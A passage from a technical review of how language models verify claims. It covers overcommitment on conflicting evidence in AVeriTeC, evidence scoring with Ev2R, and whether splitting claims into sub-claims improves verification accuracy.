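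Xu calls the models judges, but they act as verifiers. The results still matter for evaluators, because an evaluator that must decide which label an explanation supports makes much the same choice.

### A label for conflicting evidence

Xu's main source of claims was *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, an annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages published before the claim, and chose a verdict. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and these answers, then chose a verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed. The evidence for each remaining claim should therefore be enough to reach its verdict.

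*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) uses four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last covers sources that disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. One example is a politician's claim from November 2020 that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

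This definition doesn't say how to label a claim with one true part and one false part. Later annotators used a form that describes the label as fitting any claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, which would include such a claim. Under the strict rule, the claim would be false, so a model that answers "refutes" may not have misread the evidence.

Using the label whenever any piece of evidence conflicts with the rest does not work well either. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' baseline system classified each answer as supporting, refuting or irrelevant, and labelled a claim "conflicting" if it found both support and refutation. Even with the annotators' evidence, only 10% of its "conflicting" labels were correct. It often classified answers that only added context as refuting the claim.

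### The prompt and one claim worked through it

Xu took 285 claims from AVeriTeC: 150 with conflicting evidence, 35 with not enough evidence, 50 supported and 50 refuted. The models received the annotators' questions and answers, so a poor search could not cause their errors. For a second set of 250 claims, VitaminC-Mixed, Xu created conflicts by joining sentences from Wikipedia articles before and after an edit, so that one sentence supports the claim and the other refutes it. Some of these conflicts are probably just updates, where choosing the later version would be right.

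The prompt tells the model to prefer "conflicting" in any of four situations:

- The evidence supports some parts of the claim and refutes others.
- The evidence both supports and refutes the same part.
- The claim is literally true but leaves out context that would change the impression it gives.
- The claim puts a misleading frame around a true fact or number.

The prompt also forbids answering "refutes" for a conflicting claim, even if the misleading side dominates. The answer to all three of its examples is "conflicting". One example is a claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in 2019 and almost none in 2020, when the actual 2019 figure was 21,909. This claim would count as false under the strict rule.

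Xu defines overcommitment as answering "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label is "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". The paper's title refers to the conflicting case, where the model picks one side of the evidence it has been given. Searching for more evidence could help when a claim lacks it, but not when the evidence already points both ways.

The claim "face masks cause hypoxia" has only one part, so the first situation doesn't apply. The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people but includes the caveat that long use of an N95 mask could raise carbon dioxide in patients with lung disease. If that caveat counts as support, the second situation applies and the prompt requires "conflicting", which is also the dataset's label. A panel of three models answered "refutes", with an average confidence of 0.96.

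The panel's answer is defensible, although Xu treats it as a clear case of overcommitment. Hypoxia is a shortage of oxygen, and the qualification concerns carbon dioxide, so a careful reader could conclude that nothing in the evidence supports the claim.

### How often the models chose a side

The panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini decided by majority vote. Xu then tested four newer models one at a time, with their reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. The table shows how often each overcommitted.

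| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, not enough evidence | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting | VitaminC-Mixed, not enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older panel | 19% | 17% | 30% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 9% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 20% | 38% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 29% | 24% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 20% | 36% | 48% |

None of the newer models did better than the older panel on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims. This isn't a fair test of progress, because it compares single models with a panel, and more reasoning might have helped the newer models. The models also rank differently on the two datasets, with gpt-oss-120b having the highest rate on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims and the lowest on the artificial ones.

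A model can get a low rate by using "conflicting" too freely. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate of the four on AVeriTeC's conflicting claims, but it also called 18% of the one-sided claims (those labelled supported or refuted) "conflicting". It gave the right verdict on only 68% of the one-sided claims, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The panel's majority vote sometimes overrode a correct answer. Of 27 overcommitments with complete votes, 14 were unanimous and 13 had one model that did not choose a side. In one case Xu describes, the claim was that waving the British flag will result in arrest for breach of the peace. One model answered "conflicting" because the police in Northern Ireland treat some displays of flags as a public-order matter, but the other two outvoted it. When Xu let a single vote for "conflicting" block a verdict, overcommitment on conflicting claims fell from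 19% to 10%, but accuracy on one-sided claims also fell, from 78% to 67%.

### Seeing a conflict without reporting it

A model might overcommit because it misses the evidence on one side. To test this, Xu showed each model the claim and evidence again in a new conversation and asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quoted passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had overcommitted (66%), and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45 (62%). On one-sided claims that they had labelled correctly, they found both in only 8% and 12% of cases, respectively.

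These two models could therefore usually identify both sides when asked. When choosing a verdict, they may have ignored one side, or they may have considered both and decided that one was stronger, which the prompt forbids but many fact-checkers would do. The other two models failed a check that Xu had set in advance, because they often found no conflict in claims they had labelled "conflicting".

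Asking the models to list the evidence on each side before choosing a verdict helped three of the four. GPT-5.6 Terra's overcommitment on conflicting claims fell from 29% to 18%, but the share of one-sided claims it wrongly labelled "conflicting" rose from 9% to 20%. For gpt-oss-120b, overcommitment fell from 48% to 39% with no increase in false "conflicting" labels, so it seems to have become better at distinguishing conflicting claims from one-sided ones.

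The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. With a bare prompt that gave only a short phrase for each label, all four models overcommitted on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims. Part of this increase may come from the choice of aggregation rule, because the bare prompt allows a model to call a claim with one false part "refuted".

Xu reports in one passage that the detailed prompt produced more false "conflicting" labels than the bare prompt, and in another that it produced fewer. The first account fits the results table, which lists changes relative to the detailed prompt. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the detailed prompt prevented 51 overcommitments on 150 conflicting claims but added 9 false "conflicting" labels on 100 one-sided claims.

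This trade-off looks good only because more than half of the claims in Xu's sample are conflicting. In AVeriTeC's original test set, 6.3% of claims are conflicting and 87.5% are one-sided. If the rates from Xu's sample held there, then for every 1,000 claims the detailed prompt would prevent about 21 overcommitments and add about 79 false "conflicting" labels. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures would be about 22 and 26. Whether the prompt is worth using depends on how common mixed evidence is and which mistake does more harm.

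### Doubts about the correct answers

All these rates measure disagreement with the dataset, whose "conflicting" label may be unreliable. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had 100 claims annotated again and found moderate to substantial agreement on the verdict (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, or 0.62 on a variant designed for unbalanced labels). They did not report agreement for each label, and a rare label can be much less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

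Xu planned a human check but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers labelled 20 claims. They agreed on 10 when choosing among five answers. One reviewer kept the "conflicting" verdict for three claims and the other kept it for two, with no claims in common. Nine of the 20 had no definite truth condition, often because they gave no date or used a vague word such as "unfair". Twenty claims are too few to estimate how often the dataset's labels are wrong, but the result makes it hard to treat every overcommitment as a mistake. Xu acknowledges this and does not report any rate as confirmed by people.

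The rates also depend on which service hosts the model. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims. The verdicts matched only 78% of the time, and overcommitment on conflicting claims was 48% on one service and 39% on the other. Differences of a few percentage points between models therefore mean little.

### Too much caution

Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested three small models on 2,035 scientific claims. The models could answer "support", "contradict" or "not enough evidence", but had no option for mixed evidence. For each claim, a model received the five sentences from the source text that a search program ranked as most relevant. The prompt instructed the model to answer "support" only if these sentences clearly supported the claim.

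Qwen3 8B answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims (34%), and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 206 (24%). When Qwen answered "support", it was right 94% of the time. Mistral 7B more often made the opposite error, answering "support" for 179 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, compared with 35 for Qwen.

Some of Qwen's cautious verdicts may have been justified, because the five sentences could omit necessary evidence. In a separate set of 166 claims used for tuning, the five sentences included at least one relevant sentence for 94% of claims, but a claim may need several. The claims come from two collections, and all those labelled "not enough evidence" come from one of them, so the models' results may partly reflect differences in subject or style between the collections.

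The researchers expected that requiring a second model to agree would prevent mistaken verdicts. They used a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and changed the answer to "not enough evidence" whenever the two models disagreed. For Qwen, this made an already cautious system more cautious with almost no gain, correcting 11 wrong answers and overturning 133 right ones. The share of supported claims it recognised fell from 63% to 49%, while the share of its "support" answers that were correct stayed at 94%.

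### One threshold or two problems?

If a model answers "support" only when the evidence seems strong enough, raising that threshold will reduce overcommitment and increase excessive caution. Signal detection theory gives a way to separate the threshold from the ability to tell claims apart. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of supported claims that the model labels "support", and F is the share of claims without enough evidence that it also labels "support". The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that moves only its threshold changes H and F but keeps the same d′.

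| Model | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63% | 3% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 6% | 2.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 17% | 1.9 |

On this measure, Qwen and Llama are equally good at telling supported claims from those without enough evidence, and differ only in how much evidence they require to call a claim supported. Mistral requires the least and is somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of claim apart. When evidence is missing, then, excessive caution and overcommitment look largely like the same problem of how much evidence a model requires.

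Mixed evidence is harder to explain this way, because a model has to judge both the strength of the support and the strength of the refutation. Suppose it scores these at 0.9 and 0.6 and ignores any score below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, both scores count and the model detects a conflict, but at 0.7 only the support counts. Raising the threshold can therefore cause overcommitment on a mixed claim, although it prevents overcommitment when evidence is missing.

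Xu's results are consistent with two problems but don't prove there are two. On AVeriTeC, GPT-5.6 Terra overcommitted on 29% of claims with conflicting evidence but only 9% of those without enough evidence. The 9% is only 3 of 35 claims, and the two rates were nearly equal for Mistral Small 4. Xu concludes that the models underuse both the "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence" verdicts.

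A confidence threshold did not solve the problem. When Xu accepted only panel verdicts with an average confidence of at least 0.90, overcommitment on conflicting claims fell from 19% to 11%, but accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 65%. The panel's average confidence was almost as high when it overcommitted (0.90) as when it correctly chose a side (0.93).

*Improving reasoning of Large Language Models for fact checking real-world complex claims* (Chungkham, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with another method. Splitting claims into questions improved results on conflicting claims but made the model too strict with true ones. Then using a trained scoring model to choose among several answers eased the trade-off, reducing this strictness and raising macro-F1 by 18.8% relative to the baseline.

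This evidence suggests that a threshold can balance caution against overcommitment when evidence is missing, but that mixed evidence also requires a rule for which parts of a claim and which qualifications count. A test of rumour verifiers should report the two kinds of overcommitment separately, along with false "unverified" and false "conflicting" labels.

### How the AVeriTeC tasks score evidence

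A verdict can be right even if the evidence behind it is wrong. In an early test by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, ChatGPT checked a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. It correctly labelled the claim as supported, but invented a government source that gave 338% for vitamin A, which contradicts the second part of the claim. This answer would count as a success if only verdicts were scored.

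The shared tasks, in which teams test their systems on the same claims, therefore score the verdict and evidence together. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* describes the first, held in 2024, which counted a system's answer as correct only if the verdict was right and the evidence passed a quality threshold. The organisers measured quality by matching the system's questions and answers to the annotators' and calculating how much the wording overlapped.

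Scoring evidence by word overlap penalises good evidence that checks a claim in a different way. To check how much South Africans drink compared with people in other countries, one annotator might look up the country's rank and another its average consumption per person. When two annotators worked on the same claims, one's evidence scored an average of 0.22 against the other's, below the pass mark of 0.25 that Schlichtkrull and colleagues recommended.

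For the 2025 task, the organisers switched to a method based on a language model. Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Ev2R*, describe how it works:

1. The model splits the system's evidence into separate facts and checks whether the annotators' evidence supports each one.
2. It splits the annotators' evidence into facts and checks whether the system's evidence supports each one.
3. Precision is the share of the system's facts that pass the first check, and recall is the share of the annotators' facts that pass the second.

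The prompt includes a worked example about a claim that Mukesh Ambani, the richest man in Asia, had surgery for pancreatic cancer at a New York hospital on 30 October 2020. The annotators' evidence yields five facts. One is that he is Asia's richest man, and the others are the dates of a photograph, a video and a Facebook post, and the place where the photograph was taken. The system's evidence, which covers a threat against him, an astrologer's predictions and a fall in his wealth, yields six facts. The only fact in both sets is that he is Asia's richest man, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1/5.

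Even this low recall overstates the system's performance, since the matching fact has no bearing on the surgery. Recall weights every fact equally, as the averaging rule for PolitiFact claims does, so a system can gain as much from a background detail as from the fact that settles the claim.

The full Ev2R score is the average of the F1 score and a separately trained model's confidence that the system's evidence leads to the correct verdict. The confidence score helps when valid evidence differs from the annotators'. For example, one source ranks Nigeria as the sixth-largest recipient of money sent home by citizens abroad, and another ranks it seventh. Both refute a claim that it is fifth, but neither supports the other. The 2025 task considered only a system's first ten questions and used recall alone, so that extra background would not count against the system. Without the confidence score,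 it had no such protection for alternative evidence.

### How well recall matches human ratings

Teams from the 2024 task rated from 1 to 5 how much of the annotators' evidence a system's evidence covered. Akhtar and colleagues kept 278 ratings from teams that passed a quality check. The table shows the Spearman correlation between these ratings and several automatic scores, where 1 means that both rank the evidence in the same order and 0 means no relation.

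| Automatic score | Correlation with rated coverage |
|---|---|
| Ev2R recall, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.40 |
| Ev2R recall, GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Ev2R recall, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.30 |
| Ev2R recall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| Word overlap as used in the 2024 task | 0.01 |

Ev2R recall is a clear improvement on the 2024 method, which had almost no relation to the human ratings. Its correlations with those ratings are still modest, although Akhtar and colleagues call them strong, and they vary with the model used. The ratings were noisy, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which limits how well any score could match them.

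When Akhtar and colleagues removed enough evidence to change the verdict to "not enough information", GPT-4o's measure of recall fell by about 60%. When they instead randomly shuffled all the words in the evidence, it fell by only 6%. GPT-4o could apparently reconstruct the facts from the scrambled text, much as other judges supplied a rule missing from a proof. Evidence can therefore score high even if a reader couldn't follow it.

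### What a single score per claim hides

The best system in 2025 gave the right verdict with adequate evidence for 33% of the claims. This score alone does not show whether the system failed on the other claims because the verdict was wrong, the evidence was inadequate or both. The separate evidence scores published for the tasks help to explain a low overall result, but not a failure on a particular claim.

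The score also measures little of how well systems handle mixed evidence, because only 1.7% of the claims in the 2025 test set (17 out of 1,000) are labelled "conflicting". A system that never used the label would lose at most 1.7 percentage points. A system that found adequate evidence for every claim and always answered "refuted" would score almost 72%, more than twice the winning result, because that is the share of claims with that label.

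Recall also does not show which parts of a complex claim the evidence addresses. Akhtar and colleagues also tested a method that splits the claim instead of the evidence. In its worked example, the Ambani claim has four parts: that he is Asia's richest man, that he had the surgery, where it took place and when. Evidence almost identical to the annotators' contradicts the date and leaves the other three parts unsettled. A system that found all of this evidence would have 100% recall and could correctly answer "refuted" while settling only one of the four parts.

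## Splitting claims before checking them

The usual way to check a complex claim is to split it into sub-claims and check each one separately, but researchers disagree about whether this makes verdicts more accurate. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2025) tested three splitting methods with three verifiers on four datasets, and no method helped consistently. Splitting tended to help weak verifiers and long texts, and to hurt stronger verifiers on short ones. The study tested verifiers rather than evaluators of explanations, but an evaluator must also judge a claim either whole or part by part.

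### How the pipeline reaches a verdict

The system that Hu and colleagues tested works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. A search finds evidence for each sub-claim, either three Wikipedia articles or ten Google results.
3. A verifier scores each sub-claim from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports it.
4. A formula combines the scores, and the claim counts as supported if the result is above 0.5.

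For comparison, the researchers also searched for evidence on the unsplit claim and had the verifier score it whole.

The three splitting methods differ in how finely they divide claims. FActScore, which Min and colleagues designed in 2023 to score biographies written by language models, aims for statements of a single fact. VeriScore keeps only statements that evidence could verify. The third method comes from the work on WiCE, a dataset of sentences from Wikipedia. Fine splitting requires many checks. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small fact-checking models, a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

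The formula in step 4 is the harmonic mean. For n sub-claims with scores s₁ to sₙ, it is

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ).

Low scores pull this average down sharply. Hu and colleagues preferred it to taking the lowest score, because then a single mistake by the verifier could cause a true claim to be rejected.

The harmonic mean can still pass a claim on partial support. If the verifier gives "a fire has closed the central station" a score of 0.95 and "two people have died" a score of 0.35, the harmonic mean is 0.51. The rumour therefore counts as supported at a threshold of 0.5, even though the part about the deaths scores below it. When all the other parts score 1, a claim with n parts passes if its weakest part scores above 1/(n + 1). That cutoff is one third for two parts and one tenth for nine, so splitting a claim more finely can let it pass with a weaker part.

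### A weak verifier and a stronger one

WiCE is a good test of partial support because its labels distinguish sentences that the evidence supports fully, partially or not at all. Hu and colleagues counted partial support as "unsupported". They used two verifiers on this dataset: AlignScore, which is older and weaker, and a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

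| Splitting method | Average parts | AlignScore, balanced accuracy | MiniCheck, balanced accuracy | Supported claims MiniCheck passed | Unsupported claims MiniCheck passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 54.8% | 80.0% | 81 of 111 | 32 of 247 |
| VeriScore | 2.6 | 52.2% | 74.7% | 72 of 111 | 38 of 247 |
| WiCE's own | 3.1 | 56.3% | 76.8% | 73 of 111 | 30 of 247 |
| FActScore | 3.9 | 56.9% | 71.1% | 59 of 111 | 27 of 247 |

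Splitting claims with FActScore's method led MiniCheck to wrongly accept five fewer unsupported claims, but also to wrongly reject 22 more supported ones. Each extra part gives a verifier another chance to miss evidence.

Splitting raised AlignScore's balanced accuracy by two points at best. With splitting, AlignScore passed one more supported claim and eight fewer unsupported ones, a difference that could be chance on 358 claims. Its balanced accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall.

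Even a strong verifier can benefit from splitting if the pieces are not too small. On FELM, a set of ChatGPT answers about twice as long as the WiCE sentences, GPT-4o-mini was the strongest verifier. Its balanced accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.3% with VeriScore's splitting, which produced about five parts per answer. It fell to 57.9% with FActScore's, which produced nearly nine.

### Bundles of one to nine statements

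Hu and colleagues ran the experiment that bears most directly on the cause, varying the size of the claim and the number of parts separately. They took answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat in which annotators had labelled every statement, and joined neighbouring statements into 3,000 bundles of one to nine statements. They then had GPT-4o split each bundle into a fixed number of parts, from two to nine.

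| Statements in bundle | F1 without splitting | Best F1 with splitting | Parts in best split | F1 with nine parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 3 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3 or 4 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 6 | 0.62 |

Larger bundles of statements were harder to check. Splitting them recovered some of the loss, but splitting them into too many parts removed this benefit. For bundles of nine statements, splitting into nine parts was no better than not splitting. Hu and colleagues suggest using no more parts than the text has sentences.

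The fall in F1 from 0.94 to 0.62 overstates how much harder larger bundles were to verify. A bundle counted as unsupported if any of its statements was refuted, so larger bundles were more often unsupported, and F1 for "supported" depends on the proportion of supported bundles. Suppose annotators had refuted 5% of statements at random. Then 95% of single statements would be supported, but only 63% of nine-statement bundles. If a verifier passed 90% of supported bundles and 30% of unsupported ones at every size, its F1 would still fall from 0.94 to 0.87.

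This problem doesn't affect comparisons along a row, because the bundles are the same, but F1 for "supported" can still rise simply because a verifier passes more claims, supported or not. On whole Bing Chat answers, FActScore's splitting doubled MiniCheck's F1 from 0.33 to 0.66, while its balanced accuracy fell from 52% to 51%. Hu and colleagues report only F1 for the bundles, so some of the improvement from 0.62 to 0.73 may come from leniency.

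Most rumours on Twitter are one or two sentences long. For bundles of that size, the best split changed F1 by only 0.01 in either direction. But a single sentence can contain several facts, so a short tweet may be harder to check than a short bundle.

### A formula for the trade-off

Hu and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. Let A(whole) be the verifier's accuracy on the unsplit claim when the search goes well, and let e be the chance that the search goes wrong. If a correct verdict requires both a good search and a good judgement, accuracy without splitting is

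A(whole) × (1 − e).

Splitting replaces A(whole) with A(parts), which should be higher because the parts are simpler. It also adds two sources of error. One is D, the chance that the splitting distorts the claim. The other is R, the chance that at least one of the searches goes wrong, which grows with the number of parts. Accuracy with splitting is then

A(parts) × (1 − D) × (1 − R).

Splitting pays if the second expression is larger than the first, or equivalently if

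A(parts) / A(whole) > (1 − e) / [(1 − D)(1 − R)].

Two invented cases show how the same errors can produce opposite results. In both, the claim has two parts, each search independently fails 5% of the time, and splitting distorts the claim 11% of the time. The chance that both searches succeed and splitting doesn't distort the claim is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.80.

| | Weaker verifier | Stronger verifier |
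|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole claim | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy on parts | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Result without splitting | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.81 |
| Result with splitting | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | 0.92 × 0.80 = 0.74 |

Even if the stronger verifier judged every part perfectly, its result would still be only 0.80, so it could not benefit here without better splitting or better searches.

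The model leaves out an important drawback of splitting, which is that errors on separate parts compound. A(parts) has to mean the accuracy of the combined verdict, not the accuracy on each part. If the weaker verifier is right about each part 85% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets both parts right only 72% of the time. For a true claim, splitting then gives 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.58, and almost all of the gain disappears.

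Hu and colleagues did not measure D or R, so the formula organises their findings but does not test them. More searches may not mean more error, because a search for one fact can find a page that a search for the whole claim would miss. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for retrieval even where it doesn't help verification.

An evaluator that grades an explanation is given the text, so search errors don't arise. With the same invented figures, splitting would raise the weaker model's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.76 and lower the stronger one's from 0.85 to 0.82. Splitting looks better for grading explanations than for checking claims from scratch, but it could still make a strong evaluator less accurate.

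### Four ways to split a claim badly

Hu and colleagues examined cases in which the verifier judged the whole claim correctly but got it wrong once it was split, and sorted the faults into four kinds. The table illustrates them with an invented rumour: "Two people died in the central station fire after the operator locked the exits."

| Error | Faulty sub-claims | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Two people died in the fire"; "The operator locked the exits" | The order of events is lost |
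| Ambiguity | "They locked the exits" | A search may find a different incident |
| Over-splitting | "There is a central station"; "The station has exits" | Trivial truths raise the average |
| Altered meaning | "The operator did not lock the exits" | The system checks a different claim |

Omission matters most for complex claims. The two sub-claims in the first row would both be true if the operator had locked an empty building the next morning. The strict rule would then label the rumour true, even though the accusation against the operator is false. A careful evaluator that checks every item on the list would make the same mistake, because the list omits the accusation.

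Hu and colleagues give a real example, the claim that France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118 because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. Splitting it produced one sub-claim about the visas and another about the deportations, but dropped the reason. The researchers fixed this by repeating the reason in both sub-claims. This preserves the meaning, but each sub-claim again contains two facts. It may be cleaner to give the link its own sub-claim, such as "the operator locked the exits before the two people died".

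Some automatic repairs could make this error more common. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that checks sub-claims for grammatical signs of a second fact. It usefully catches missing names. When a model split a sentence about Albert Einstein and wrote "He received the Nobel Prize", the program put the name back. But it also treats adverbial clauses, such as those beginning with "after" or "because", as a reason to split again. It would therefore tend to split the station rumour where the accusation lies.

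If splitting a claim changes its meaning, a verifier can judge a false claim to be true. One model was asked to split the claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and it wrote four sub-claims that each denied it. A verifier that correctly supported all four denials would then support the original false claim.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the errors to find out how common they are. GPT-4o agreed with human assessors on 83% of a sample of 100. FActScore split claims too finely far more often than VeriScore, which more often left out context.

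With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, a prompt to find and fix faulty splits raised balanced accuracy on all three datasets tested, including the PolitiFact claims that Chen and colleagues had split into questions. The repaired versions also did better than no splitting on every dataset, by 0.1 to 3 percentage points. This is some of the better evidence for splitting, although part of the gain may come from the prompt also allowing the model to leave a clear claim whole.

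### Teaching a verifier to check every part

To stop a verifier from accepting partial support, developers can also train it on examples of partial support, as *MiniCheck* did. GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported it only when combined. GPT-4 then wrote one document using all the sentences and others that each left one sentence out. A model trained on these claim-document pairs learns that a claim can be unsupported even when the document supports nearly all of it.

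The study then tested whether splitting still helped, using a collection of ten datasets in which people had judged claims against documents. It split claims into two to four facts and required the document to support all of them. (One dataset consisted of single facts already, so it needed no splitting.)

| Verifier | Balanced accuracy, whole claims | Change with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | +0.3 |
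| Best MiniCheck model | 74.7% | −1.4 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | +1.1 |
| AlignScore with extra training | 72.7% | +0.5 |
| SummaC-CV | 62.1% | −3.3 |

Splitting changed the scores of the eight verifiers tested by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. AlignScore gained 2.3 points from the new training data but only 1.1 from splitting. The training also adds no computation to each check, whereas splitting multiplied the computation by two to four.

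These results are from 2024, the models are now old, and the verifiers received the right documents from the start. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether splitting claims improves a search. The tests more closely resemble an evaluator grading an explanation, and for that task the results give little reason to split claims.

In the study by Hu and colleagues, the stronger verifier on WiCE belongs to a family of models trained to check several facts at once. Splitting claims may have hurt its performance partly because of this training, and not only because the verifier was strong.

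### When extra reasoning replaces splitting

A model can also consider the different parts of a claim by reasoning about it several times. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B reason ten separate times about each of 2,495 claims that contain numbers or dates. They chose a verdict either by majority vote or with a second model trained to recognise reasoning likely to be right. The table gives F1 for each label.

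| Method | True | False | Conflicting | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Majority vote, with splitting | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Trained selection | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Trained selection, with splitting | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Splitting claims into yes-or-no questions made no overall difference to the majority vote and slightly lowered the score of the better method. The loss came almost entirely from "conflicting" claims, where one might expect separate questions to help most.

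Chungkham and colleagues give two reasons for their result. Ten attempts already cover different aspects of a claim, which makes the questions redundant. Some questions also concern irrelevant details and lead the model away from a correct answer. Irrelevant details also misled the model when claims weren't split. One claim listed several policies in the Republican Party's 1956 platform. The evidence confirmed them but also included a passage about the 1928 platform. In nine of ten attempts, the model treated the older date as a contradiction and answered "conflicting". The trained model picked the tenth attempt, which was correct.

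### Learning how finely to split

Supporters of splitting can reply that these tests used fixed splitting methods, which suit some verifiers and not others. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) measured several verifiers' confidence on claims with different numbers of facts. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident on claims with one fact, an older Llama model on claims with two, and a fine-tuned T5 model on claims with four.

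The researchers then trained a small program to decide repeatedly whether to split a claim in two or stop, rewarding it for increases in the verifier's confidence. They report an average accuracy gain of 0.12 over fixed methods, but only for claims of two or four facts from answers by Perplexity, an AI search engine. They describe the improvement on ChatGPT's claims as negligible, but a simple average of their published results shows a loss of about 0.11.

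A change in leniency would explain both figures. On ChatGPT's four-fact claims, four fixed methods all scored exactly 83.5% with one version of the verifier. Identical scores suggest that the verifier gave every claim the same answer, presumably "false", and that 83.5% of the claims were false. The same reasoning suggests that only about 39% of Perplexity's four-fact claims were false. A method that answered "true" more often would score higher on Perplexity's claims and lower on ChatGPT's, even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones.

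Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, found direct evidence of such leniency. When they ran Lu and colleagues' method on Bing Chat's answers, it split each answer into fewer than two parts on average. It passed 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. They argue that an unsupported answer usually mixes true and false statements, so unless the system isolates the false statement, a search is unlikely to find the evidence against it, and the system accepts the whole answer because of the true statements. ChatGPT's tendency to pass incomplete explanations of rumours may have a similar cause. The Bing Chat test used the method's original verifier, a small Llama model, which may also have contributed to the leniency.

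Magomere and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to split claims into sub-claims that lead the verifier to the right verdict and meet a quality checklist. Before writing the sub-claims, the model lists relations such as cause and time order so that it can preserve them. Across six tests, its average balanced accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 69.6% for VeriScore's prompt, 64.7% for Lu and colleagues' method and 64.3% for FActScore's prompt.

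On Bing Chat's answers, the new model was much more balanced than the older method, accepting 61% of supported answers and rejecting 50% of unsupported ones. The published table makes the older method look better, with a "macro-F1" of 67.6% against 59.2%, but these figures match the F1 for "supported" alone. Averaged over both labels, the scores would be about 41% for the older method and 55% for the new model.

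The tests compare ways of splitting claims with one another, not with leaving claims whole. Hu and colleagues used the same verifier and harmonic mean on two of the datasets, which allows a rough comparison. Without splitting, they got 56.8% balanced accuracy on FELM and 52.2% on Bing Chat's answers. The trained splitting model got 56.4% and 55.5%. Learning how to split seems to avoid most of the damage from splitting and may help with long answers, but it has not produced a large gain over leaving claims whole.

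Splitting has a clearer purpose when one part of a claim cannot be checked until another is resolved. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fact in Fragments*, give the example of a claim about an ambassador of the football club that trains at the Ciutat Esportiva Joan Gamper. Their system first identifies the club as FC Barcelona from its training ground, then uses the name in the next sub-claim. With GPT-3.5, it beat earlier systems on five datasets. On HOVER, whose claims take several linked steps to check, its accuracy was 78.9% against 77.0%. The system also filters its evidence and chooses worked examples for each sub-claim, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of splitting.

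### Scoring the whole claim along with its parts

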